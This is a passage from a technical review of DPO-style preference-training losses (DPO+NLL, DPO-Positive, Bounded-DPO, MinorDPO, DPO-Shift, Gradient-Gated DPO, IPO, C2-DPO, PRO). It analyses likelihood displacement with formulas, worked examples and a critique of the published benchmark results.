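Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, also found that SFT beforehand does not stop the preferred response from losing probability during DPO. They trained Pythia-410M on Anthropic dialogue and tried Ren and Sutherland's extended SFT stage, which trains on both responses in each pair. The preferred response's log-probability then fell by 12.2 during DPO, compared with 11.9 after ordinary SFT. Unrelated responses did lose less probability with the extended stage, 20.3 log units instead of 27.6.

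The changes in log-probability explain only part of the reasoning results. On GSM8K, preferred solutions became less likely under DPO and more likely under DPO+NLL, which fits the large difference in accuracy. On MATH and ARC-Challenge, their log-probability rose slightly under DPO, but DPO improved results only on ARC-Challenge, by five points. Something other than displacement must have limited its performance on MATH.

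*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers another explanation, that DPO teaches a model to tell good reasoning from bad but not necessarily to produce it, because the preferred response may be very unlike what the model would write. The distinction between recognizing good reasoning and producing it is sound, but the reason doesn't fit this experiment, because the model wrote most of the preferred solutions itself.

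The experiment also provides evidence missing from GSM8K-RANK. DPO+NLL beat SFT trained on the preferred solutions by 7.9 points on GSM8K, 5.0 on ARC-Challenge and 0.9 on MATH, so training against wrong solutions seems to have helped when the loss also kept the right ones likely. SFT made both right and wrong solutions more likely. Pang and colleagues tuned α and β for their own method, which may have widened its lead, but probably not by enough to explain the gap on GSM8K.

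They tested three tasks whose answers a program can check, using solutions from a recent version of the model, so both responses in a pair were fairly likely to begin with. They leave open whether the SFT term is needed for responses from other sources or for general instructions without a single best answer. The refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues is one case outside reasoning in which an SFT term prevented the harm.

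### Use in 2025 and 2026

Both methods are still used, DPO+NLL more widely. For version 2 of its model, the Bielik team tried DPO, PPO and three other preference losses before choosing DPO-Positive. It trained on about 72,000 preference examples, with β = 0.05 and λ = 2.5. In the team's report, the penalty appears outside the factor β. If the code did the same, this λ would correspond to 50 in the formula above, so developers can't safely copy a value of λ without checking where it enters the loss. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026) describes DPO-Positive training on 114,000 examples, followed by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

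The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), on a family of Chinese language models, reports using β = 0.1 and an SFT weight of 0.2. It describes the SFT term as crucial for performance, citing Pang and colleagues. The developers also excluded end-of-response tokens from the loss. The preferred and rejected responses both contain these tokens, so DPO would try to raise and lower the same token's probability at once, a simple case of gradient entanglement.

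Machine translation researchers adopted a similar combination early. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) describes Contrastive Preference Optimization, which adds SFT to a DPO-style loss and drops the reference model to save computation.

For models that process images or video, developers often use Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO), which combines DPO and SFT with a third term that judges each response separately as good or bad. *Skywork R1V2* (2025) uses MPO to prepare a reasoning model for reinforcement learning. The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an MPO stage with about 580,000 samples. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) drops the third term and does not divide the SFT loss by length, so that it matches the DPO loss in size. Pang and colleagues do divide by length, and omitting that step makes the SFT term much stronger for the same α.

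Most of these reports show that developers use the added terms, but not how much the terms contribute. *CoRe* (2026), which describes a system that rewrites queries for video search, compares DPO directly with MPO. With DPO, the log-probabilities of both preferred and dispreferred outputs collapsed, and MPO prevented this. Because MPO adds two terms to DPO, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the SFT term.

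The combination is also easy to set up in TRL, an open-source training library that lets developers list the DPO and SFT losses together and give each a weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives an example with both weights set to 1.

### What the added terms leave open

Cho and colleagues object that DPO-Positive still allows the model to lower the loss by changing only the likelihood of the dispreferred response. They also argue that, depending on α, DPO+NLL either fails to correct DPO or lets the SFT term dominate. The running example illustrates both points. All losses in the table use β = 0.1, DPO-Positive uses λ = 5, and DPO+NLL sums over tokens.

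| Preferred | Dispreferred | DPO | DPO-Positive | DPO+NLL, α = 0.1 | DPO+NLL, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (reference) | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 1.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 2.23 |
| 0.2 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 1.90 |

Both remedies give a lower loss to the model that raised the probability of the preferred response to 0.8 than to the one that lowered the preferred response to 0.2 and the dispreferred one to 0.01. But the model in the last row, which almost never produces the dispreferred response, has the lowest loss under DPO-Positive and under DPO+NLL with α = 0.1. Only DPO+NLL with α = 1 gives a lower loss to the model that raised the preferred response to 0.8. If the preferred response stays at 0.2, the DPO-Positive loss drops below its starting value once the dispreferred response is 64 times less likely than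 at the start. For this to happen with a 100-token response, the probability of each token only has to fall by about 4%.

Cho and colleagues go too far when they describe the DPO-Positive penalty as substantial only near zero probability. Halving the preferred response's probability already added a penalty larger than the whole improvement that DPO recorded. The loss allows a poor solution, but the gradient still pushes strongly towards a better one.

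DPO-Positive fared differently in their two experiments. In a toy task with four prompts and four possible responses to each, training a small network with DPO-Positive kept the probabilities of the preferred responses near their starting values, reduced those of the dispreferred responses to zero and made some unranked responses more likely. Training with DPO+NLL made the preferred responses more likely, as intended.

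The other experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, trained for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. Here DPO-Positive did raise the probability of the preferred responses, and it stayed closer to the reference model than DPO+NLL did, with a KL divergence of 240 compared with 347. DPO+NLL pushed the probability of the preferred responses towards 1. When asked to solve X² + 3 = 12, the model trained with DPO+NLL wrote a long chain of meaningless fractions.

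This shows that the SFT term can't prevent overfitting, but 100 epochs is far more than usual, and plain DPO drifted even further, to 372. So DPO+NLL does move away from the reference model, but that objection isn't a reason to prefer DPO. After one to three epochs on the full datasets, both remedies scored within 1.6 points of DPO, sometimes higher and sometimes lower, on tests of instruction following and mathematics. Each result comes from a single run.

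### Why SFT did not prevent the GSM8K-RANK collapse

The losses in the GSM8K-RANK experiment already contained an SFT term, but without a constraint they still made the models worse than SFT alone. One likely reason is that Wang, Li and colleagues applied SFT to the reference solution of each problem, while the ranking loss compared eight other solutions. SFT could raise the likelihood of good solutions among those eight only to the extent that they resembled the reference solution. DPO+NLL instead applies SFT to the preferred response in each pair.

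The push against dispreferred solutions also lasted longer. The unconstrained AFT loss averages log-probabilities over tokens, which for 100-token solutions has the same effect on the sigmoid as setting β to 0.01. For a single pair, the weight then halves once the gap between the two total log-probabilities has grown by about 110, compared with 11 for DPO with β = 0.1. RRHF's push on a misordered pair doesn't fade.

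A stronger initial push is a less convincing explanation. In Pang and colleagues' loss, the downward weight for a 100-token response starts at five times the SFT weight. In AFT, the ranking weights add up to less than 1, so if the code averaged the SFT loss too, the ranking push was never stronger than SFT. Model size may also have mattered, since Pang and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model and the collapse occurred in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

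Even adding an SFT term on the correct solutions might not have been enough, since accuracy on GSM8K-RANK did not simply follow their probability. The SFT term raises the probability of its target and of similar text, but it leaves w⁻ unchanged, so the ranking loss still pushes down a wrong solution's correct steps and ordinary wording just as strongly.

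## Bounding the push on the dispreferred response: Bounded-DPO and related losses

DPO-Positive and DPO+NLL strengthen the push to make the preferred response more likely. Bounded-DPO, which Cho and colleagues introduced in June 2025, instead limits how much the loss can be reduced by making the dispreferred response less likely. MinorDPO, DPO-Shift and Gradient-Gated DPO also weaken DPO's downward push, each by a different rule. All four methods keep the logistic function and the reference model, and change only how the dispreferred score enters the loss.

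### A mixture in place of the dispreferred probability

Bounded-DPO replaces the model's probability for the dispreferred response with a weighted average of the model's and the reference model's probabilities:

P_mix(y⁻ | x) = λ P(y⁻ | x) + (1 − λ) P_ref(y⁻ | x)

L = −log σ(βu)

u = log(P(y⁺ | x) / P_mix(y⁻ | x)) − log(P_ref(y⁺ | x) / P_ref(y⁻ | x))

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, usually 0.5. With λ = 1 the loss is ordinary DPO, and with λ = 0 the dispreferred response drops out of it. In terms of DPO's scores, the bounded margin is

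u = s⁺ − log(λ exp(s⁻) + 1 − λ)

As the dispreferred response becomes less likely, exp(s⁻) approaches zero and the second term approaches log(1 − λ). The dispreferred response can therefore add at most −log(1 − λ) to the margin (0.69 for λ = 0.5), and any further increase has to come from the preferred response.

The gradient weights are

w⁺ = β σ(−βu)

w⁻ = β σ(−βu) × λ P(y⁻ | x) / P_mix(y⁻ | x)

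The extra factor in w⁻ is the model's share of the mixture. It equals λ at the start of training, falls towards 0 as the dispreferred response becomes less likely, and rises towards 1 if that response becomes much more likely. The table shows the weights for β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5 when the preferred response stays at its reference probability.

| Dispreferred probability | DPO, both responses | Bounded-DPO, preferred | Bounded-DPO, dispreferred |
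|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (reference) | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 0.044 | 0.049 | 0.0044 |
| 0.001 | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.0005 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.024 | 0.048 | 0.0000005 |

With Bounded-DPO's bound, the downward push on the dispreferred response nearly disappears, while the upward push on the preferred response stays close to its starting value. In DPO, the sigmoid weakens both pushes together.

Cho and colleagues argue that the method is stable by examining the gradient with respect to the probability P(y⁻ | x) itself. DPO's gradient contains the factor 1/P(y⁻ | x), which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Bounded-DPO has λ/P_mix(y⁻ | x) instead, which cannot exceed 10 in the running example. This comparison overstates DPO's instability, because DPO's weight on the log-probability never exceeds β.

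For long responses, the bound takes effect early. A 100-token response becomes ten times less likely when the probability of each token falls by only 2.3%, and by then the downward weight has dropped from a half to an eleventh of the upward weight. Bounded-DPO then trains almost entirely on the preferred response, and the downward push grows again only if the dispreferred response becomes more likely.

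### The running example

The table compares DPO and Bounded-DPO on the models used earlier, with β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5.

| Preferred | Dispreferred | DPO margin | Bounded margin | DPO loss | Bounded-DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (reference) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 1.61 | 1.05 | 0.616 | 0.642 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 1.61 | −0.10 | 0.616 | 0.698 |
| 0.2 | 10⁻⁶ | 10.82 | 0.00 | 0.292 | 0.693 |
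| 0.001 | 10⁻²⁰ | 37.76 | −5.30 | 0.023 | 0.993 |

For the model in the third row, the mixture is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.055. The ratio of the preferred response's probability to the mixture is 0.2/0.055 = 3.64, down from 4 at the start, so the bounded margin is log(3.64/4) = −0.10. Bounded-DPO therefore scores this change as slightly harmful, although DPO rewards it.

In the fourth row, the model has reduced the probability of the dispreferred response almost to zero, but this only offsets the increase in loss from halving the probability of the preferred one. The last row has the lowest DPO loss in the table and the highest Bounded-DPO loss.

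Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the Bounded-DPO loss reaches its minimum only when the preferred response has probability 1 and the dispreferred one has probability 0. SFT on the preferred response leads to the same point, so the quality of the preferred responses matters here as it does for DPO+NLL. Unlike the constant push from an SFT term, Bounded-DPO's upward push weakens as the preferred response's log-probability rises. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, it halves after a rise of about 10.

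The fading seems to help in the 100-epoch stress test on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The model trained with Bounded-DPO ended with a KL divergence of 177 from the reference model, about half that of DPO+NLL and the lowest of the four losses tested. The preferred responses became more likely, and the combined probability of the two responses in a pair stayed high, whereas it declined under DPO. When asked to solve X² + 3 = 12, the Bounded-DPO model made one slip but arrived at 3 and −3.

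### A floor under the preferred response

The bound on the dispreferred response also implies one for the preferred response. If training starts from the reference model and the loss for a pair falls at every step, then

P(y⁺ | x) ≥ (1 − λ) P_ref(y⁺ | x)

The proof takes three steps. At the start, the model and the reference model are identical, so the mixture equals P_ref(y⁻ | x). The loss falls only when the ratio inside it rises, so at every later step

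P(y⁺ | x) / P_mix(y⁻ | x) ≥ P_ref(y⁺ | x) / P_ref(y⁻ | x)

The mixture is never below (1 − λ) P_ref(y⁻ | x), because the model's contribution cannot be negative. Multiplying both sides by the mixture and substituting this lower limit gives the result. In the running example, the lower limit is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the model in the fourth row of the table reaches it.

This would be a strict limit for long responses. With λ = 0.5, the probability of a 100-token preferred response could fall by at most half, or only about 0.7% per token on average. DPO often lowers preferred log-probabilities by many times that amount.

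But the proof covers a single pair whose own loss never rises above its starting value, whereas training lowers an average over many pairs. Suppose one pair's preferred response becomes 400 times less likely, falling from 0.4 to 0.001, while its dispreferred response vanishes. The loss for that pair rises from 0.69 to 0.99, but the average over two pairs stays at 0.69 if the other pair's loss falls to 0.39. If the other pair's dispreferred response is also nearly gone, its preferred log-probability has to rise by 6.6, which over 100 tokens is an increase in probability of about 7% per token. Training could easily produce this result, since the average sets no minimum for the probability of either preferred response. Training also uses small batches, so even the average over the whole dataset can rise from one step to the next.

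Cho and colleagues also leave out prompts with several pairs. In a ranked list, the second-best response is the preferred one when paired with the third and the dispreferred one when paired with the first. The loss on one pair then lowers the probability of a response that the loss on another pair is supposed to protect. The floor therefore describes the loss on a single pair, but does not guarantee anything about a preferred response in a real dataset.

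### Benchmark results

Cho and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the preferred responses and then applied each preference loss. They trained on UltraFeedback for IFEval, a test of whether a model follows checkable instructions, and on the UltraInteract reasoning data for GSM8K. The IFEval score is the average of four accuracies, measured per prompt and per instruction, each under a strict and a lenient standard.

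| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 23.03 | – | – |
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO+NLL | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| MinorDPO | 26.05 | – | – |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO scored highest in all three comparisons. On the small model it also beat SLiC and two other preference losses, ORPO and SPPO, the better of which reached 26.57. Training took as long as it did with DPO.

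Bounded-DPO's leads are small in absolute terms. On IFEval's strict whole-prompt measure, it passed 14 more of the 541 prompts than DPO on each model, and six more than DPO-Positive on the 0.5B model. On GSM8K, it solved 33 more of the 1,319 test problems than DPO and 12 more than DPO-Positive.

Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, so they can't measure how much a score would change with another random seed. They also reported the best combination of learning rate and number of epochs for each method, and picking the best of several noisy runs tends to inflate scores. An accuracy near 20% on 541 prompts has a standard error of about 1.7 points from the choice of prompts alone, although part of this error cancels when models are compared on the same prompts.

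The lead over DPO is more credible than it looks from these numbers, because it recurs across two model sizes and two benchmarks. In a separate test with all other settings equal, Bounded-DPO also beat DPO at every value of λ tried, with λ = 0.5 the best overall. The evidence that Bounded-DPO is better than DPO-Positive is much weaker, since it consists of gaps of about 0.7, 1.8 and 0.9 points from single runs.

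### MinorDPO

MinorDPO cuts the push off completely. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minor DPO reject penalty to increase training robustness*, proposed it in August 2024 with the loss

L = −log σ(β(s⁺ − max(0, s⁻)))

MinorDPO is the same as DPO when the dispreferred response is more likely under the model being trained than under the reference model. Otherwise, the dispreferred score drops out of the loss, w⁻ is zero, and the loss only pushes the preferred response up. The 2023 boundary constraint set its limit a fixed distance below the preferred score and reversed the push when the dispreferred score fell below that limit. MinorDPO uses the dispreferred response's probability under the reference model as its limit, so it adds no hyperparameter to tune.

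Every dispreferred response starts training at that limit, so MinorDPO pushes it down only after something else, usually the upward push on a similar preferred response, has made it more likely. Bounded-DPO is close to a smooth version of this rule, but it gives a credit of up to 0.69 for lowering the dispreferred response below the limit, while MinorDPO gives none. In the running example, the model with probabilities 0.2 and 0.01 has a MinorDPO loss of 0.73, higher than the starting loss of 0.69.

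The argument that gives Bounded-DPO a floor also applies here, and the floor is higher. If the loss for a pair never rises above its starting value, s⁺ must be at least max(0, s⁻), so the preferred response never becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. The same limits apply, because training lowers the average loss over all pairs, and the loss for a single pair can still rise.

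Xie and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-7B-Chat for one epoch on mathematical pairs with nearly identical responses and tested it on GSM8K. They varied β from 0.02 to 0.2 at two learning rates. MinorDPO won in most settings and had the top score at both learning rates, while DPO lost in every setting. They show these scores only in a plot, so the size of the lead is hard to judge.

The clearest result is that DPO with β = 0.02 or 0.04 was unstable at the higher learning rate, producing a model that repeated tokens and could not be scored. DPO-Positive also repeated tokens occasionally at β = 0.02, even with a penalty weight of 50, ten times the weight Cho and colleagues used. DPO's accuracy fell as β decreased, which is further evidence against treating a small β as the safe choice.

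Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker push on dispreferred responses can cause underfitting on some data, and suggest a higher learning rate to compensate. They don't report ranking accuracy, so we can't tell how much, if at all, the cutoff lowers it. On IFEval, MinorDPO scored 0.8 points above DPO and 1.1 below Bounded-DPO, again in single runs.

### DPO-Shift

DPO-Shift, from February 2025, scales the dispreferred score down by a constant factor. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, use the loss

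L = −log σ(β(s⁺ − f s⁻))

with f between 0 and 1, either fixed or changing gradually during training. The downward weight is f times the upward weight throughout. This weakens the push but does not bound it, as a comparison of the losses shows. The table gives the amount each loss adds to its margin when only the dispreferred response becomes less likely.

| Loss | 10 times less likely | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
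|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.30 | 6.91 | 13.82 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 2.19 | 6.56 | 13.12 |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| MinorDPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under DPO-Shift with f = 0.95, the move from (0.4, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.01) still counts as an improvement of 1.49. It would count as harm only if f were below 0.30.

The factor has another effect, which becomes visible when the expression inside the loss is rewritten as

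s⁺ − f s⁻ = f m + (1 − f) s⁺

The DPO loss doesn't change when both scores fall by the same amount. With f below 1, such a fall raises the loss. With f above 1, it lowers the loss, so training can improve the objective by making both responses less likely. Yang and colleagues tried f = 1.05 with Llama-3-8B, and the model soon produced unreadable text.

They also prove that a smaller f trades margin for preferred probability. Compared with a DPO step from the same starting point, a DPO-Shift step changes the preferred log-probability by an extra amount proportional to (1 − f) ∇s⁺ · ∇s⁻. It changes the margin by an extra amount proportional to (1 − f)(∇s⁺ · ∇s⁻ − ‖∇s⁻‖²), which is usually negative. In the earlier example of gradient entanglement, with squared gradient lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, one step has these effects:

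| f | Preferred | Dispreferred | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 0.95 | −0.75 | −3.55 | +2.8 |
| 0.75 | +0.25 | −1.75 | +2 |
| 0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1 |

Bounded-DPO with λ = 0.5 starts training with the weights in the last row, then reduces the downward weight further as the dispreferred response becomes less likely.

Yang and colleagues found a positive inner product for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs. For these pairs, a smaller f protects the preferred response. The margin term was negative for 81.7% of pairs, for which a smaller f reduces the margin. Their trained models follow the same pattern. Ranking accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response has the higher DPO score, dropped steadily as f decreased, though they report this only in plots. At f = 0.99, it had hardly changed, and the preferred responses were already visibly more likely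 than under DPO.

For quality, they used MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4o scored out of 10.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| f = 0.75 | 6.44 | 6.70 |
| f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| f rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

Strong scaling clearly hurt performance. Results near f = 1 were mixed, with seven of the 16 settings beating DPO on Llama and three on Qwen. The best setting for each model beat DPO by about 0.2 points, but with 16 attempts per model, that lead could be due to chance.

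With f = 0.95, the preferred responses in the test set had a perplexity of 4.5, compared with 19.0 under DPO, which means an average token probability of 0.22 instead of 0.05. Yet the same setting scored no higher than DPO on MT-Bench for either model, so preventing this much likelihood displacement did not by itself produce better conversations. In a separate comparison, DPO-Shift consistently beat DPO when f was close to 1, but the judge saw a reference answer from the dataset and had to consider how close each reply came to it. That test favors a model trained to stay close to such answers.

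### Gradient-Gated DPO

A constant f weakens the push on every pair, including those where the dispreferred response is still likely. Gradient-Gated DPO, which Mouiche and Bahi introduced in May 2026, sets the factor for each pair from the current probability of the dispreferred response:

L = −log σ(β(s⁺ − G s⁻))

G = σ(50 (p − 0.10))

Here p is the geometric mean of the dispreferred response's token probabilities, and the training code treats the gate G as a constant. At p = 0.2, G is 0.99 and the loss is practically DPO. G falls to 0.5 at p = 0.10 and to 0.08 at p = 0.05. A token-level version instead uses the least likely tenth of the tokens and a threshold of 0.005. With that setting, G can't fall below 0.44, so it always keeps a substantial part of the push on the dispreferred response.

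The gate depends on a response's absolute probability, while Bounded-DPO and MinorDPO depend on how far that probability has fallen below the reference model's. If a response is improbable at the start of training, the gate therefore allows only a weak push down from the first step, even if the model scores it above the preferred response.

Mouiche and Bahi measured changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M on Anthropic dialogue. Their table also includes IPO, whose squared loss stops widening the margin once it reaches a set target.

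| Loss | Margin | Preferred | Dispreferred | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.40 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Gated, whole response | +8.48 | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |
| Gated, token level | +8.90 | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 |

With the gate, the preferred log-probability rose slightly instead of falling sharply, but the margin was about 40% smaller than DPO's. IPO ended with the same margin as the whole-response gate and removed most of the fall, so much of the gate's benefit may come from widening the margin less. The gate still did better than IPO at that margin, especially on unrelated responses.

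DPO-Shift barely helped in this test, although it had strongly changed the preferred probabilities in experiments by Yang and colleagues. One possible reason, suggested by the entanglement example, is that a factor close to 1 reverses the fall only if the gradients of the two responses are not too closely aligned, which depends on the model and the data.

With the same thresholds, the gated loss made preferred responses more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. DPO did not always need correcting, since on LLaMA-7B it lowered the preferred log-probability by only 0.06 on Anthropic dialogue and raised it by 1.13 on UltraFeedback. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the tests of different thresholds, which used Pythia-410M with the same training budget, DPO lowered the preferred log-probability by 4.84 instead of 11.90, and Mouiche and Bahi do not explain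 the difference. In those tests, the whole-response gate needed a threshold of at least 0.05 to stop the preferred response from losing probability.

The evidence on text quality comes from a pilot with 30 prompts. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 preferred the gated models' outputs to those of their ungated counterparts in 52% to 69% of comparisons, depending on the model and the loss. With so few prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The comparisons also reuse the same prompts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests would be. The small models often repeated themselves with or without the gate.

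## Fixing the level of the scores as well as the gap

Bounded-DPO and similar losses limit how hard training pushes the dispreferred response down. Other researchers add a condition that fixes the level of the scores. They do this because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so a model can reach the ideal gap at almost any level of probability.

### One condition for two probabilities

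Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, treat DPO as a classifier that predicts which of two responses won. Suppose the target is a probability q that the preferred response wins, with q below 1. The loss for a pair is then lowest when

P(y⁺ | x) / P(y⁻ | x) = (q / (1 − q))^(1/β) × P_ref(y⁺ | x) / P_ref(y⁻ | x)

This is one equation with two unknowns. In the running example, the reference probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1. With β = 1 and q = 5/6, the ratio must grow by a factor of 5, from 4 to 20. All three models below satisfy the equation.

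| Preferred | Dispreferred | All others | DPO loss, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.979 | 0.18 |

The preferred response can't rise above 0.952, because the two probabilities would add up to more than 1, but nothing limits how far they can fall together. Ordinary DPO sets q to 1, so no finite gap is ideal. Developers still stop training at some finite gap, and the loss doesn't fix the level of the probabilities there either.

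This freedom doesn't explain why probabilities usually drift down rather than up. Guo, Li and Chen suggest a reason in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. After pretraining or SFT, the responses in a dataset are far more likely than meaningless text, so their probability can fall a long way when further training erodes what the model learned earlier. Once the gap is wide enough, the DPO loss does almost nothing to restore that probability.

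### IPO: a finite target for the gap

Azar and colleagues proposed IPO in 2023 to stop the margin from growing without limit. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the derivation. IPO replaces the reward in the RLHF objective with the probability of beating a response drawn from a fixed model, and keeps a KL penalty with weight τ. The optimal model's probability for each response is the reference model's probability times exp(win rate/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

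Suppose the preferred response always beats the dispreferred one, and opponents come equally often from the two. If a response wins half the time against itself, the win rates are 75% and 25%. Their difference of 0.5, divided by τ, gives the target for DPO's margin m:

L_IPO = (m − 1/(2τ))²

w⁺ = w⁻ = 2(1/(2τ) − m)

The push reaches zero at the target and reverses beyond it. With τ = 0.31, the target is 1.61, the logarithm of 5, so all three models in the table have an IPO loss of practically zero. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) had already pointed out that IPO keeps the ratio of the two probabilities close to the reference ratio but doesn't keep either probability close to its own reference value.

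A finite target for the gap still helps. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) cites a synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO could avoid overfitting. In Mouiche and Bahi's Pythia-410M test, IPO avoided most of the displacement seen under DPO, even though lower scores with the same gap would satisfy its loss equally well.

A finite target doesn't require the squared loss. Asadi and colleagues note that DPO with q below 1, known as conservative DPO, also has one.

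IPO uses the same target for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) explains that this target is too high for pairs of nearly equal quality and too low for pairs with a clear winner. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that it can also be too low to correct the reference model's mistakes. If the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.01 and the dispreferred one 0.4, meeting a target of 1.61 raises their ratio from 1/40 to 1/8. The IPO loss is then zero, but the model still ranks the dispreferred response higher.

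### C2-DPO: constraining the two probabilities together

Asadi and colleagues supply the missing condition with a second equation. They called the method C-3DPO in the first version of their paper, from February 2025, and C2-DPO later. For a function φ that always increases or always decreases, they require

φ(P(y⁺ | x)) + φ(P(y⁻ | x)) = φ(P_ref(y⁺ | x)) + φ(P_ref(y⁻ | x))

The right-hand side is fixed, so the two probabilities can't both rise or both fall. If the ratio has also grown, the preferred response must be more likely than under the reference model and the dispreferred one less likely. If the dispreferred response's probability had not fallen, the larger ratio would mean that the preferred response's probability had risen, and the two sides could not be equal.

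Asadi and colleagues test two choices of φ. The logarithm keeps the product of the two probabilities constant, so s⁺ + s⁻ = 0 for DPO's scores, while the identity function keeps their sum constant. In the running example with a ratio of 20, the only solution is 0.894 and 0.045 with the logarithm, or 0.476 and 0.024 with the identity.

Training uses a penalty instead of an exact constraint. For the logarithm, the squared version is

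L = −log σ(βm) + λ(s⁺ + s⁻)²

w⁺ = βσ(−βm) − 2λ(s⁺ + s⁻)

w⁻ = βσ(−βm) + 2λ(s⁺ + s⁻)

When both scores have fallen, their sum is negative, so the penalty strengthens the upward push and weakens the downward one by the same amount. The table shows both squared penalties, before multiplication by λ, for the models with a ratio of 20.

| Preferred | Dispreferred | Logarithm | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
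| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 8.97 | 0.75 |
| 0.02 | 0.001 | 57.8 | 10.0 |

With the logarithm, the penalty eventually stops the dispreferred score from falling, because the preferred score can't rise once that response has a probability of 1. The identity penalty protects the preferred response but doesn't limit how far the dispreferred score can fall. With the preferred response at a probability of 0.5, both this penalty and the DPO loss approach zero as the dispreferred response's probability approaches zero.

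Asadi and colleagues used λ = 0.0002, which makes the penalty gentle. With β = 0.1 and a margin of 10, the DPO weight is 0.027, and the logarithmic penalty cancels the downward push only when the two scores add up to −67, for example at −28.5 and −38.5. But the penalty can matter sooner, because in the gradient entanglement example the preferred response stopped falling once the upward weight was 1.25 times the downward one. At the same margin, the penalty produces that ratio when the scores add up to about −7.5.

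The proof requires both equations to hold exactly, so it gives no guarantee for training with a soft penalty. A shared network must also balance this penalty across many pairs.

In their main experiment, Asadi and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-SFT on UltraFeedback and compared it with a DPO model on 200 held-out prompts, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. The logarithmic versions did best and also scored above DPO-Positive and two other methods on MT-Bench. These results are shown only in plots. Asadi and colleagues also report an improvement over DPO on Reddit summaries at higher sampling temperatures.

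They also observed that raising the preferred response's probability did not always give the best model. The best results usually came from making some unseen answers more likely. A constraint that fixes the total probability of a pair leaves no extra probability for such answers, so it could prevent a useful change as well as a harmful one.

### Restoring the missing part of the DPO loss

Guo and colleagues split the DPO loss in two. For one pair, with z = βm, the split is a simple identity:

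log(1 + exp(−z)) = −z/2 + ½ [log(1 + exp(−z)) + log(1 + exp(z))]

The term −z/2 has a constant gradient that pushes the preferred score up and the dispreferred one down. The term in brackets is the regularizer, which doesn't depend on which response was preferred and is smallest when z is zero. For a margin of 1.61 and β = 1, the two terms are about −0.80 and 0.99, and their sum before rounding gives a loss of about 0.18.

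In theory, the regularizer compares every possible response with every other, and it reaches its minimum only when the model equals the reference model. Standard DPO computes it only for the pairs in the dataset, where it limits the gap between the two responses' scores but does not constrain their level. But the regularizer needs no preference labels, so it can include responses that nobody ranked.

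Comparing all responses is impossible, so Guo and colleagues group the unranked ones into a single "hyper response". Its probability is 1 minus the sum of the ranked responses' probabilities, which DPO computes anyway. They call the method Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO). It is unrelated to Preference Ranking Optimization, which is also abbreviated PRO.

For pairs, one version of the method amounts to DPO with added ties. The loss treats each ranked response as equally good as the hyper response. With s_H for the hyper response's score and a setting η between 0 and 1, the loss is proportional to

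ℓ(s⁺ − s⁻) + ((1 − η)/η) [t(s⁺ − s_H) + t(s⁻ − s_H)]

ℓ(d) = log(1 + exp(−βd))

t(d) = ℓ(d) + ℓ(−d)

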